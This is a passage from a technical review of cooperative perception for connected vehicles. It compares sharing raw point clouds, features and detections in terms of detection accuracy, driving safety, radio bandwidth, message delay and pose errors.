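A shortage of training data could hurt raw-data sharing in particular, because merged point clouds vary more than those from one car. Mehr and colleagues argue that the small size of existing datasets limits how well models perform. Their simulated dataset has 102,200 frames, about nine times as many as OPV2V, but nobody has used it to compare sharing raw data with sharing detections under otherwise equal conditions.

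Mismatched scanners may explain part of the V2X-Real results. Sharing raw data outperformed sharing outputs by the most among the vehicles, the only group with matching LiDARs, and did worse than sharing outputs when a roadside unit was the ego agent. But raw data still did slightly better in the other mixed group, so a mismatch doesn't always make it the worse choice. The groups also differ in viewpoint and traffic, so a fair test would change only the scanners.

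Alignment is a better explanation for the two cars. The table shows AP@0.7 on V2V4Real with SECOND, by distance from the Tesla:

| Distance | No sharing | Raw data | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 58.7% | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| 30–50 m | 28.7% | 25.3% | 38.5% |
| 50–100 m | 5.0% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

Close to the Tesla, where its own scanner already measured vehicles well, both kinds of sharing lowered the score at the stricter threshold. A small error in the Ford's relative position would have this effect, because it would put slightly displaced points or boxes next to accurate ones. At the looser threshold of 0.5, sharing raised the score at this range, which suggests that the cars still detected the vehicles but placed them less accurately.

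Li and colleagues estimated alignment errors in both real datasets by comparing the labels that each agent's data gave for the same object. The offsets along one horizontal axis varied about seven times as much in V2V4Real as in V2U4Real. For V2U4Real, the team had refined the alignment by matching the point clouds and then correcting them by hand. The better alignment may be one reason raw data did well with the drone.

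The scoring rules probably hide some position errors. If both cars' data contain a vehicle, the Tesla's label counts as the truth, so displaced evidence from the Ford lowers the score. But if only the Ford's data contain it, the researchers convert the Ford's label to the Tesla's coordinates using the same measured pose as for the Ford's points and boxes. An error in that pose moves the label and the prediction together, so the score barely changes, even though the vehicle would be in the wrong place on the Tesla's map on the road. The gains beyond 50 metres may therefore be smaller in use than in these tests.

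However, alignment can't easily explain V2X-Real's roadside result, because fixed units should be easier to align than moving cars. The type of object can't easily explain it either, because pedestrian detection gained the most from raw data at the roundabout but hardly gained at all between V2X-Real's units.

The amount of overlap between the agents' views should matter too, because raw data helps most with objects that several agents each see poorly. The roundabout results fit this, since the advantage of raw data grows with the distance to the nearest unit.

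The V2V4Real results fit this explanation only when the detector was PointPillars. Beyond 50 metres, sharing raw data scored 11.4 points higher at AP@0.5 than sharing detections with PointPillars, but 8.5 points lower with SECOND. Perhaps SECOND needs fewer laser points to detect a vehicle, so one car's view was enough more often. Researchers could check this by grouping objects by how many laser points each agent contributed, but none of these comparisons did.

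The kind of partner may also matter. On V2XSet, a simulated dataset with both vehicles and roadside units, Guo and colleagues gave the ego car one partner at a time. Another vehicle helped more when the partners shared features or outputs, while a roadside unit helped more when they shared raw data. Guo and colleagues suggest that the roadside units may have had higher-resolution sensors, and that features computed from a raised viewpoint are harder to merge with a car's own. In V2X-Real, by contrast, sharing outputs did best relative to sharing raw data when roadside units were involved.

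### From detections to driving

A detector's average score doesn't show how long a person goes undetected, which matters to a moving vehicle. In a hallway with eight pedestrians, Yang and colleagues compared LiDARs on the corners of a robot with LiDARs on the ceiling, using the same sensor type and detection thresholds. They counted each gap in which a person went undetected between two successful detections. The robot's sensors had 107 gaps and the ceiling sensors had 4. Within 3 metres of the robot, where a collision is most likely, the counts were 37 and 4. Most of the robot's gaps lasted between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The test measured only perception, so it doesn't show how many of these gaps would have changed the robot's path.

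In *CooperDrive*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how sharing detections affects driving, using two Toyota Sienna minivans. One van detected objects with its LiDAR and sent their bounding boxes to the other, which was approaching or turning at junctions. In one left turn, an obstruction hid a third vehicle coming from the left. The turning van's own sensors detected that vehicle only as it entered the area where their paths crossed, but the other van had reported it from the start, so the turning van could plan an early stop.

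The researchers kept the van's planning software the same and simply gave it a longer list of objects. For a possible conflict at a distance s, the planner limits the van's speed to:

v = √(2 a s)

Here a is the hardest braking the planner allows. If a is 3 metres per second squared, the limit is 30 mph at 30 metres from the conflict and 17 mph at 10 metres. A hidden car has no effect on this limit until it appears on the list, so an earlier report leads to earlier and gentler braking. The combined results for all scenarios were:

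| Measure | Ego van alone | With shared boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted time to a collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
| Braking needed to avoid a crash | 0.312 m/s² | 0.060 m/s² |
| Shortest distance to the conflict area | 2.01 m | 4.12 m |
| Planning steps that broke a safety limit | 18% | 2% |

These are large improvements in safety margins, but no collisions took place, so they don't measure crashes avoided. Even the van on its own needed to brake at only 0.3 metres per second squared, while hard braking is about 7. Qu and colleagues used the share of planning steps that broke a limit as a substitute for a collision rate. They don't report the number of runs or how much the results varied between them.

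The planner's design also makes some of the improvement almost inevitable. Adding an object can lower the speed limit but never raise it, so a false detection could also make the van more cautious and improve some of these measures. Assessing this drawback would require knowing how often the van slowed unnecessarily and how much longer its journeys took. The team compared output sharing only with no sharing, so the tests don't show whether sharing raw data or features would have done better.

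Guo and colleagues compared the three ways of sharing in the CARLA simulator. They started with 32 routes through a virtual town and kept those that the driving software completed without a violation when it had perfect perception. The published collision rates imply that 19 routes remained. Any later failure therefore probably came from perception, but the results don't cover routes where the planner itself has trouble.

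The ego car's partners were roadside units. A new one appeared every five seconds, 12 metres ahead of the car on the right side of the road. The driving score for each route was the percentage completed before the first violation, multiplied by a penalty factor for each incident. A car that completes 80 percent of a route and has one incident with a factor of 0.6 scores 48.

| Perception | Driving score | Routes with a collision | Average share of route completed |
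|---|---|---|---|
| Ego car alone | 69.1 | 7 of 19 | 74.7% |
| Raw data | 77.1 | 5 of 19 | 79.4% |
| Outputs | 78.9 | 5 of 19 | 88.0% |
| Features (F-Cooper) | 75.9 | 6 of 19 | 81.7% |
| Features (V2X-ViT) | 81.0 | 5 of 19 | 87.9% |

Every kind of sharing raised the driving score, by between 6.8 and 11.9 points. The best methods had collisions on only two fewer routes than the car alone, which is weak evidence that sharing reduces collisions. Even if sharing changed the outcome on only those two routes, both changes would be improvements by chance one time in four.

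Sharing outputs scored 1.8 points higher than sharing raw data here, the reverse of most detection tests, but a gap that small over 19 routes can't settle which is better for driving. With each method, the car had a collision on five routes. The clearest difference was that it completed more of each route with outputs. The partners' placement may also matter. A roadside unit was always 12 metres ahead, so the car always had help, but never from a partner far down a side street, where a second view might be most useful.

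Guo and colleagues also looked at the last 10 seconds of each run, where AP was lower on routes that ended in a violation. With raw data sharing, it was 50 percent on those routes and 56 percent on the others. With output sharing, it was 51 percent and 61 percent. Only one of six types of perception error had a statistically significant link with violations. In this type, the ego car alone had failed to detect an object correctly, and sharing produced a box for it in the wrong place. Each extra error of this type raised the odds of a violation by 1.9 percent, so 20 extra errors would raise them by about 46 percent.

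The link between misplaced boxes and collisions is tentative. Its p-value was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and six independent tests would have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one such result even if no type of error mattered. Busy junctions could also increase both. Researchers could test whether misplaced boxes cause collisions by replaying the same routes with only those boxes corrected.

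## How much data must be sent, and can radio links carry it?

A list of bounding boxes for detected objects usually takes less than 1 Mbps, which vehicle radios can carry. Full point clouds and uncompressed feature maps take tens to thousands of Mbps, but the car-to-car radios in one recent road test delivered only about 1 or 2 Mbps. Sharing raw data or features is therefore practical only if the sender can leave out most of the data.

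### From megabytes to megabits

Dataset papers often give the size of a message in megabytes (MB) per frame. A byte has 8 bits and a LiDAR usually makes ten sweeps a second, so:

data rate in Mbps = megabytes per frame × 8 × 10

Xu and colleagues list 0.96 MB of raw data per frame for the two cars in V2V4Real, which comes to about 77 Mbps. The table gives the same calculation for their other messages and for Li and colleagues' car and drone. Its last two columns show how long one frame takes to send at 27 Mbps, the nominal rate of older vehicle radios, and at 1.6 Mbps, a realistic rate for some current ones.

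| Message | Size per frame | Data rate | Time at 27 Mbps | Time at 1.6 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V4Real, boxes | 0.003 MB | 0.24 Mbps | 1 ms | 15 ms |
| V2V4Real, compressed features | 0.20 MB | 16 Mbps | 59 ms | 1.0 s |
| V2V4Real, raw data | 0.96 MB | 77 Mbps | 284 ms | 4.8 s |
| V2U4Real, boxes | 0.009 MB | 0.72 Mbps | 3 ms | 45 ms |
| V2U4Real, compressed features | 0.65 MB | 52 Mbps | 193 ms | 3.3 s |
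| V2U4Real, raw data | 3.18 MB | 254 Mbps | 942 ms | 15.9 s |

At ten frames a second, each frame has to go out within 100 milliseconds. The faster link can carry V2V4Real's compressed features and the boxes from both datasets. The slower link moves 20 kilobytes (KB) in 100 milliseconds, so it can carry only boxes.

Better scanners produce more raw data to send. V2U4Real's scanners have 128 beams and V2V4Real's have 32, which probably explains most of the difference in point cloud size. The size of a full feature map depends instead on the area it covers, the cell size and the number of channels. The size of a box list depends on how many objects the sender detects.

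### When features outweigh the point cloud

The V2V4Real features in the table are small only because a neural network has compressed them 32-fold. Without compression, they would take 6.4 MB per frame, or 512 Mbps, almost seven times as much as the point cloud.

The gap is even larger in *CoSDH*. For simulated cars in OPV2V, Xu and colleagues list 83.1 Mbps per sender for raw data and 2,640 Mbps for several methods that share full feature maps. Their grid covers 281.6 by 76.8 metres in cells 0.4 metres wide, which makes 704 × 192 cells. With 64 channels of 32-bit numbers, one frame takes:

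704 × 192 × 64 × 32 ≈ 277 million bits

At ten frames a second, the data rate would be 2,768 Mbps. This matches the published 2,640 Mbps if a megabit means 2²⁰ (1,048,576) bits, a common convention in computing. The same calculation gives the published 500 Mbps for V2X-Sim, which uses a grid of 160 × 160 cells.

The feature map is about 32 times as large as the point cloud, mostly because it stores 64 numbers for every cell, including empty ones.

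CoSDH's own uncompressed features take 1,155 Mbps, or 7/16 of 2,640 Mbps. That ratio is consistent with three smaller maps whose sides are one half, one quarter and one eighth as long, with 64, 128 and 256 channels respectively (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 7/16). The compression and cell selection described earlier reduce the rate to about 2 Mbps, far below the rate for raw data.

### From one sender to ten

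Published data rates usually count only what one sender transmits to one ego agent. On a real street, every car may want to receive data. If N cars each produce messages at a rate r, the total load depends on how they send them:

- everyone sends to one ego car: (N − 1) × r
- everyone broadcasts one message to all: N × r
- everyone sends a separate message to every other car: N × (N − 1) × r

For ten cars with V2V4Real's message sizes, the totals are:

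| Message | One ego car | Broadcast | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 2.2 Mbps | 2.4 Mbps | 22 Mbps |
| Compressed features | 144 Mbps | 160 Mbps | 1,440 Mbps |
| Raw data | 691 Mbps | 768 Mbps | 6,912 Mbps |

Boxes and raw points suit broadcasting because each receiver can convert them to its own coordinates. Features are often unsuitable because the sender computes or selects them for one receiver. In the V2V4Real tests, the sender converted its point cloud to the ego car's coordinates before computing features, so its feature map fitted only that car. In CoSDH, the sender uses one receiver's demand mask to choose which cells to send, so each receiver needs a separate message.

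Even when cars broadcast their object lists, the total number of object reports can grow faster than the number of cars. If each of ten cars reports the other nine, the channel carries 90 object reports per round. With 100 cars it carries 9,900. In *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026) studied dense traffic using NR-V2X, the 5G standard for direct links between vehicles. They warn that the European object-sharing service may significantly increase the load on the radio channel, and conclude that engineers should design the rules for choosing which objects to report together with the rules for using the channel.

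Cars within radio range also have to share the same spectrum. In *SGCP*, Zhang and colleagues divide it into subchannels, allow each link at most one, and do not let two cars send to each other at the same time. They calculate each link's rate with Shannon's formula, which gives the theoretical maximum for a noisy channel:

rate = B × log₂(1 + S / (I + σ²))

B is the width of the subchannel, S the strength of the received signal, I the interference from other transmitters and σ² the noise. Suppose four links each get 5 MHz of a 20 MHz channel. If the signal is 15 times as strong as the interference and noise together, each link can carry at most 5 × log₂(16) = 20 Mbps. If interference grows until the interference and noise together are as strong as the signal, the maximum falls to 5 Mbps.

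### Nominal and measured radio speeds

The 27 Mbps figure comes from DSRC, an older Wi-Fi-based standard for vehicle radios. In *CoSDH*, Xu and colleagues divide it among four senders, giving each 6.75 Mbps. Under that limit, CoSDH's AP@0.7 on OPV2V hardly changed, while V2VNet's fell by about 5 points. Where2comm lost about 1.5 points at a total of 27 Mbps, 7.5 at 5 Mbps and 14.5 at 1 Mbps, where it was less accurate than sharing boxes.

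Measured rates are much closer to the bottom of that range. In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) fitted three cars and a roadside unit with commercial C-V2X radios, which use mobile-phone technology for direct links. The radios used a 20 MHz channel and followed LTE-V2X Release 14, an earlier standard than NR-V2X. The team recorded at junctions, motorway ramps and car parks.

They cut each message into packets of 2,100 bytes and sent one every millisecond, which would be 16.8 Mbps if every packet got through on time. Dividing their published message sizes by the delivery times gives only 0.6 to 2.2 Mbps. The rate varied as the cars moved and competed for the channel. For CoSDH and ERMVP, another feature-sharing method, all the times correspond to 1.6 Mbps, so the team probably calculated those times from an average rate.

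In an earlier study, *SEE-V2X*, some of the same researchers compared what applications need with what commercial radios deliver (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They imitated the traffic of popular applications under different radio settings and report that small configuration details affect performance. So 1.6 Mbps is not a fixed limit for C-V2X, and newer radios may do better. But V2V4Real's compressed features would need ten times that rate for a single sender.

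### How small is a list of objects?

Object messages fit these links easily if their format is compact. On a test bed in Dresden, Germany, the system in *VALISENS* (2025) could report 81 objects ten times a second, and messages took at most 5 milliseconds to arrive. The paper gives the data rate as 33 kilobytes per second in one place and 33 kilobits per second in another. The first figure, about 0.26 Mbps, is more plausible because it allows about 41 bytes per object in each report, rather than only 5.

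The roadside units that Yang and colleagues installed around a roundabout use a much larger format, about 1,151 bytes per object for the box, class and tracking data. A unit tracking 20 objects would send 1.8 Mbps in this format but only 0.07 Mbps at 41 bytes per object. A 5G network can carry the larger messages, but a single unit sending them could fill the C-V2X link in *CooperScene*.

Qu and colleagues shared bounding boxes between two minivans using only 0.09 Mbps. They compare this with more than 660 Mbps for feature-sharing methods on V2V4Real, over 7,000 times as much, but that figure seems to be for uncompressed features. V2V4Real's compressed features take 16 Mbps, which is about 180 times as much as the minivans' boxes and still too much for the C-V2X link.

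### Sending everything through 5G

Mobile networks have more capacity than direct car-to-car radios. The Dresden test bed reached 80 Mbps for uploads and 65 Mbps for downloads, although the vehicle used two mobile providers at once to get its high download rate. Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CoInfra*, tested how much a commercial 5G network could carry from the 14 roadside units to a cloud server:

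| Message from each unit | Size | All 14 units at 10 Hz | Average delay | 95% arrive within | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 1–2 KB | 1–2 Mbps | 24.2 ms | 38.2 ms | 0% |
| Cropped point cloud | 30–40 KB | 34–45 Mbps | 44.3 ms | 64.7 ms | 0% |
| Two compressed images | 500–600 KB | 560–670 Mbps | 2.19 s | 4.27 s | 63.75% |

The cropped point clouds were about 20 times as large as the boxes but took less than twice as long to send. Much of the delay over 5G is the fixed time needed to schedule the transmission and pass it through the network, so a slightly larger message adds little delay.

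The images failed because they exceeded the network's capacity. Suppose a unit produces 44 Mbps and its link can carry 20. The queue then grows by 24 megabits every second until the network starts dropping data. After one second, a new message already has to wait 1.2 seconds. If the units did send ten pairs of images a second, a loss of 63.75 percent means only about 16 Mbps per unit got through.

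Boban and colleagues call sending raw sensor data practically infeasible with the bandwidth of V2X networks. That holds for complete sweeps, but Ning and colleagues removed the ground points from their point clouds and sent the rest with no losses. The cropped clouds are about 4 percent of the size of V2V4Real's full ones. Whether they keep enough of raw data's advantage over boxes depends on what the cropping removes, and the communication test didn't measure detection.

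Bad weather hardly changed the average delay for messages of 1 to 12 KB, which stayed between 28 and 33 milliseconds, but it made long delays more common. At busy times, 0.16 percent of messages took over 100 milliseconds in clear weather and 0.42 percent in snow. With 14 units and independent delays, at least one unit's message would take over 100 milliseconds in about 6 percent of frames in snow (1 − 0.9958¹⁴).

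### Computing takes time too

In Yang and colleagues' test of almost 840,000 object messages, data took an average of 80.4 milliseconds to get from the sensors to the cloud over 5G. Computing on the roadside unit took 52.1 milliseconds and transmission took 28.3, so even instant transmission would cut the delay by only about a third. With local Wi-Fi, transmission took 2.3 milliseconds and the total was 54.4.

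The 80.4 milliseconds end when the message reaches the cloud. The server still has to merge the detections and send them to a vehicle. If the download took as long as the upload, the vehicle would have the data after about 109 milliseconds, plus the time for merging. Qu and colleagues linked vans directly instead of through the cloud, and averaged 89 milliseconds for everything from sensing to planning.

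Sharing raw data leaves nearly all the computing to the receiver, while sharing outputs leaves most of it to the sender, which can reuse detections it has already made for itself. Sharing features splits the work, but a sender with several receivers may have to compute features separately in each receiver's coordinates. Xu and colleagues measured 15 milliseconds for the main part of CoSDH's encoder, so this part alone would take 60 milliseconds for four receivers processed one after another.

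Sending less data can also require more computing or an extra message. CoSDH takes 1 millisecond to make a demand mask and 3 milliseconds to choose which cells to supply. Xu and colleagues argue that exchanging masks adds only 3 milliseconds overall, because the sender computes its features while the mask is on its way. They assume about 20 milliseconds for the two transmissions, but an uncompressed mask with one bit for each of the 704 × 192 cells would take 84 milliseconds to send at 1.6 Mbps.

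Whether compression saves time depends on the link:

total delay = computing time + message size / data rate

Removing 30 KB from a message saves 150 milliseconds at 1.6 Mbps but only 3 milliseconds at 80 Mbps. If the selection step takes 10 milliseconds, it reduces the total delay by 140 milliseconds over the slower radio but adds 7 milliseconds over the faster one.

### Why the best detector can lose

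Slow links can reverse the ranking of detection methods. Wu and colleagues retrained six feature-sharing methods on *CooperScene* and scored each one twice, with unlimited capacity and with simulated C-V2X delays. The table gives AP@0.5 for cars when an ego car receives data from two other cars and a roadside unit:

| Method | Data per frame | Time to deliver | AP@0.5, unlimited | AP@0.5, C-V2X |
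|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30.0 MB | 107 s | 75% | 23% |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 MB | 12.4 s | 75% | 50% |
| V2VAM | 1.27 MB | 11.3 s | 78% | 54% |
| ERMVP | 1.04 MB | 5.2 s | 81% | 56% |
| V2X-ViT | 1.01 MB | 10.0 s | 74% | 52% |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 73% | 61% |

Although CoSDH scores lowest with unlimited capacity, it scores highest over C-V2X because its messages are by far the smallest. Even its data arrive almost a second late, by which time a car travelling at 40 mph has moved 16 metres.

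V2VNet had the largest drop, from 81 to 32 percent at the looser threshold of 0.3. Wu and colleagues describe the loss as "upto 49%", which is in percentage points, but V2VNet lost 60 percent of its original score. Detectors that used only one car's sensors scored between 34 and 38 percent at this threshold, slightly better than V2VNet did with shared data.

Extra senders also made V2VNet less accurate when capacity was limited. Its AP@0.3 fell from 43 percent with data from the roadside unit alone to 32 percent with all three senders, but with unlimited capacity it rose from 55 to 81 percent. Each sender adds another view but also takes up capacity, which delays everyone's data. ERMVP fell from 66 to 64 percent when the roadside unit joined two other cars. CoSDH kept improving, from 57 percent with the roadside unit alone to 75 percent with all three.

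In another test, about 38 percent of packets never arrived even though the data fit within the radio link's capacity, and accuracy was lower than with an ideal link. Each car sent only a thinned-out set of laser points from inside the labelled boxes, which a real car could not select so perfectly.

### Sending only what has changed

If a full message takes almost a second to arrive, a sender can also send a small, fast message with the most urgent updates. *Fresh, Not Full* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2026) tested this with CoSDH and *CooperScene*'s recordings. It used a delivery time of 893 milliseconds for a full set of messages from three senders, totaling 178.5 KB, so the ego car worked with features eight frames old. This delay cut AP@0.7 from 23.8 to 17.0 percent.

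The team then added a second stream, small enough to arrive within the frame it described. They compared several ways of choosing which cells to put in it. The best was to rank each cell by how much it had changed:

change = average of |z − h| over all channels

Here z is the sender's current feature and h is the feature the receiver already has for that cell. Sending the cells that had changed most recovered about 80 percent of the lost accuracy with 6 percent of the data in the full messages. Choosing the cells most likely to contain an object recovered less than 5 percent, and choosing at random recovered about 8 percent. A parked car, for example, gets a high confidence score even though the receiver's old data already show it in the right place.

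An update slightly too large to arrive on time can be much less useful than a smaller one. At 1.6 Mbps, a link can deliver only 20 KB in a tenth of a second, or 11.2 percent of the full 178.5 KB. In a smaller test, a stream with 11.3 percent of the full data arrived one frame late and scored 5.4 points lower than a stream with 6.1 percent.

To measure the change, the sender keeps a copy of the receiver's feature map and updates it by the same rules. For each cell, it can instruct the receiver to keep the old feature, clear it, use a prediction or replace it with a new feature. Both machines run the same prediction network, and the sender selects a prediction only if it matches the current feature closely enough. Signalling this takes about 1 byte per cell, compared with 12 for a new feature. When the receiver used predictions without this check, AP fell by 6.7 points.

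The 80 percent result assumes that the link can also deliver the full messages ten times a second. These averaged 106 KB per frame in the test, or 8.5 Mbps, which is over five times the link's rate. A second version, Mirror-JEPA, is more realistic because it sends a full message only once every ten frames and checked updates in between. It averages 15.3 KB per frame, or 1.2 Mbps, which the link can carry.

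Yang and colleagues scored Mirror-JEPA by how well boxes overlapped when seen from above. Its AP@0.5 was 68.9 percent, compared with 54.4 percent for full messages that arrived late and 70.3 percent for full messages with no delay. Mirror-JEPA therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to the slow link without a faster radio, at least in a replay of recorded data.

On the road, the sender's copy of the receiver's map could become wrong. In the replay, the sender always had each message's arrival time in advance, and its copy matched the receiver's map in all 95,446 checks. If the radio loses an update and the sender doesn't detect the loss, the two maps no longer match, and later updates may leave out cells that the receiver needs. The receiver would have to confirm what it got, which takes more capacity. The sender also needs a separate copy for each receiver, so its computing and its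 messages both grow with the number of receivers.

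## What happens when positions are wrong or messages arrive late?

A late message shows moving objects where they used to be, and an error in the sender's estimate of its own position or orientation shifts or rotates everything it reports. In several tests, fairly small errors of both kinds made sharing less accurate than using one vehicle's sensors alone. Receivers can often correct part of the error, but the best correction depends on what caused the error and what the message contains.

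### How far a box can move

Suppose a car 4.5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide is driving at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph. A message that is 100 milliseconds old places it 1.5 metres too far back. If two boxes have the same size and heading, and one is shifted by a distance d along a side of length s, their overlap is:

IoU = (s − d) / (s + d)

For the late message, this gives 3/6 = 0.5.

If the message is fresh but the sender's heading is wrong by 1 degree, the reported position of an object 60 metres away shifts by 60 × tan 1° ≈ 1.05 metres, at right angles to the line between the sender and the object. If the sender is directly behind the detected car on a straight road, the shift is sideways and the IoU falls to 0.85/2.95 = 0.29. The same shift along the car's length would leave an IoU of 0.62.

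Rearranging the formula gives the largest shift that still passes an IoU threshold T, which is s(1 − T)/(1 + T):

| Shift | Limit at IoU 0.5 | Limit at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Car, along its length | 1.50 m | 0.79 m |
| Car, sideways | 0.63 m | 0.34 m |
| Pedestrian, box 0.6 m square | 0.20 m | 0.11 m |

At the stricter threshold, an otherwise perfect box for this car fails after a delay of 53 milliseconds, or with a heading error of a third of a degree at 60 metres.

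When a message arrives late, only moving objects appear in the wrong place, and the fastest are off by the most. An error in the sender's position shifts every object by the same amount, while a heading error shifts objects more the farther they are from the sender. These patterns can help a receiver work out what caused a misalignment.

### Smears, blurs and duplicates

If the ego car has also measured the displaced car, the merged point cloud contains two offset copies of that car's surfaces. The late message can make the car appear 6 metres long, and the heading error can make it appear almost 3 metres wide. The detector may fit an oversized box around both copies.

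In a feature map with cells 0.8 metres wide, a shift of 1.5 metres is almost two cells. If the receiver keeps the maximum of each channel, high values for the car's rear corner appear in two places. If it averages the maps instead, it mixes the corner with whatever is two cells away and weakens both.

With shared boxes, the outcome depends on the NMS threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the late box overlaps the ego car's own box enough for NMS to delete one of them, possibly the accurate one. The box shifted sideways has an IoU of 0.29 with the ego car's own box, just below the threshold, so NMS keeps both and the ego car lists the same car twice.

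If only the sender detected the car, no other data conflicts with the sender's. All three kinds of message then produce one plausible car in the wrong place, and the receiver has no sign of the error.

### A tenth of a second and a whole second

For V2V4Real, Xu and colleagues simulated a delay of 100 milliseconds by replacing the Ford's latest sweep with the previous one. For V2U4Real, Li and colleagues used delays of up to a second. The table gives AP@0.7 in percent, with V2U4Real's validation set in the last two columns:

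| What the ego vehicle uses | V2V4Real, no added delay | V2V4Real, 100 ms | V2U4Real, no added delay | V2U4Real, up to 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own data only | 22.0 | 22.0 | 12.75 | 12.75 |
| Raw data | 32.1 | 25.8 | 30.97 | 13.99 |
| Outputs | 26.7 | 22.4 | 27.74 | 16.18 |
| Features (CoBEVT) | 36.0 | 29.7 | 22.38 | 16.05 |
| Features (V2X-ViT) | 36.9 | 29.3 | 25.99 | 26.00 |
| Features (CoAlign) | – | – | 36.61 | 33.33 |

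With two cars, a delay of a tenth of a second removed nearly all of the advantage of sharing outputs at this threshold. At the looser threshold of 0.5, sharing outputs still scored 50.2 percent, compared with 39.8 percent for the Tesla alone, which again suggests that the system detected real vehicles but placed them slightly wrong. Most of the recorded route was highway, where a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres during the delay, reducing the IoU between its reported and actual boxes to 0.2.

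Detection accuracy fell most far from the Tesla. Beyond 50 metres, AP@0.7 dropped from 21.1 to 9.5 percent with shared raw data and from 17.3 to 7.8 percent with shared outputs. Within 30 metres, where the Tesla had plenty of its own fresh data, both lost less than 3 points.

Sharing raw data between the car and drone lost more than half its score. On the harder test set, delay lowered the score to 9.63 percent for sharing raw data and 8.14 percent for sharing finished detections, both below the 10.05 percent the car scored without sharing. CoAlign still scored 15.58 percent.

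This does not prove that delay harms raw data most. Li and colleagues modelled the delay as the sum of system overhead, transmission time and computing time, so the much larger raw messages may also have arrived later. But boxes take almost no time to send, and their score still fell by 11.6 points on the validation set.

V2X-ViT's results on the two datasets are hard to reconcile. Its score did not change on V2U4Real, which Li and colleagues attribute to its delay compensation, but it fell 7.6 points on V2V4Real, more than any other method's.

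In both output-sharing tests, the receiver merged the late boxes with NMS without first moving them to where the objects should be by then. A receiver that made this correction, using the speeds and timestamps in ETSI's messages, could probably do better.

### Adding position errors

In an early simulated test, *V2X-ViT* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) combined a 100-millisecond delay with random pose errors with standard deviations of 0.2 metres and 0.2 degrees. AP@0.7 fell from 71.0 to 38.4 percent when vehicles shared raw data and from 62.0 to 30.7 percent when they shared finished detections. The ego vehicle alone scored 40.2 percent, so both kinds of sharing did worse than no sharing at this threshold. The paper's own model, also called V2X-ViT, fell only from 71.2 to 61.4 percent.

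Liu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *mmCooper*, used errors of the same size on four datasets. (One table's caption gives the position error in milliseconds, but the main text makes clear that it is in metres.) These are the AP@0.7 scores in percent:

| Dataset | No sharing | Outputs | Full features | mmCooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V (simulated) | 48.7 | 59.5 | 70.8 | 78.1 |
| V2XSet (simulated) | 40.2 | 30.8 | 59.4 | 65.9 |
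| DAIR-V2X (real) | 43.6 | 34.5 | 39.4 | 48.3 |
| V2V4Real (real) | 24.7 | 17.8 | 28.8 | 31.5 |

Output sharing scored lower than no sharing on three of the four datasets, including both real ones. The first two V2XSet scores are almost identical to those in *V2X-ViT*, so they probably come from the same measurement and should not count as independent support. On DAIR-V2X, even sharing full features scored lower than sharing nothing.

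mmCooper sends boxes for regions where the sender is confident, features where it is less sure, and nothing where its confidence is low. To allow for misalignment, the receiver compares each of its cells with a 3 × 3 block of the sender's cells. It also uses the merged features to score each received box, discard poor ones and shift the rest. Without this last step, mmCooper's AP@0.7 on DAIR-V2X fell from 48.3 to 44.3 percent.

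In *NegoCollab*, Shao and colleagues increased the position error in steps. Outputs have an advantage among machines with different networks, because a box means the same thing whichever network produced it. The table gives AP@0.7 in percent with no error and with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6, presumably in metres:

| Agents | No sharing | Outputs (0 / 0.3 / 0.6) | NegoCollab features (0 / 0.3 / 0.6) |
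|---|---|---|---|
| First LiDAR and first camera | 35.0 | 74.3 / 20.1 / 11.5 | 76.5 / 42.5 / 27.6 |
| Both LiDAR types | 68.7 | 89.3 / 27.1 / 16.9 | 85.4 / 58.2 / 42.7 |
| Both camera types | 10.6 | 29.0 / 7.7 / 4.3 | 31.9 / 14.6 / 8.6 |
| All four types | 34.2 | 72.5 / 19.7 / 10.6 | 55.5 / 36.5 / 29.2 |

With exact positions, sharing outputs clearly scored best for all four types. At an error of 0.3, it scored worse than no sharing in every group, which fits the limit of 0.34 metres for a sideways shift. Shao and colleagues explain that merging features by similarity of content compensates for some of the position error.

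They conclude that features are more practical because position errors are almost unavoidable. But at an error of 0.6, sharing their features also scored worse than sharing nothing in all four groups. Features degrade more slowly than boxes here, but a receiver with position errors that large would score better at this threshold by ignoring the messages.

### Moving old data to the present

For boxes, the receiver can use the motion model described earlier, which moves each object along at its reported speed. The remaining error after a delay τ is roughly:

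error = (speed error) × τ + ½ × (unexpected acceleration) × τ²

Suppose the car at 15 metres per second brakes at 7 metres per second squared just after the measurement, and its reported speed was already 1 metre per second too high. After 100 milliseconds, the prediction is wrong by 0.1 + 0.035 = 0.135 metres, and the IoU is 0.94, compared with 0.5 without prediction. After a full second, it is wrong by 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 metres, a car length, so the boxes no longer overlap. Prediction therefore works well for short delays but cannot correct for a one-second delay when traffic is changing speed.

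Correcting for message delay also depends on accurate clocks. If the two machines' clocks differ by 50 milliseconds, the receiver misjudges the age of every message and misplaces a car travelling at 15 metres per second by 0.75 metres. Li and colleagues synchronised the computers on their car and drone to GPS time.

A feature map has no list of objects with speeds, so a network has to estimate the motion. In *Sparse2comm*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in three steps:

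1. The sender stacks its four most recent feature maps, and a network estimates a velocity for every cell.
2. The sender transmits these velocities with its features.
3. The receiver multiplies each velocity by the age of the message and moves the features that far.

A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 3 metres in 200 milliseconds, so the software has to shift its features by almost four cells of 0.8 metres. During training, the software compares the shifted features with those the sender computed from later sweeps, so nobody has to label speeds by hand. The method still assumes steady motion, as the simplest prediction for boxes does.

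The receiver's own movement adds a separate error when the sender has already converted its data to the receiver's coordinates. At 15 metres per second, the receiver moves 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds, so even parked cars appear in the wrong place. V2X-ViT corrects this by warping the whole map from the receiver's old pose to its current one. The receiver can do this accurately because it measures its own motion.

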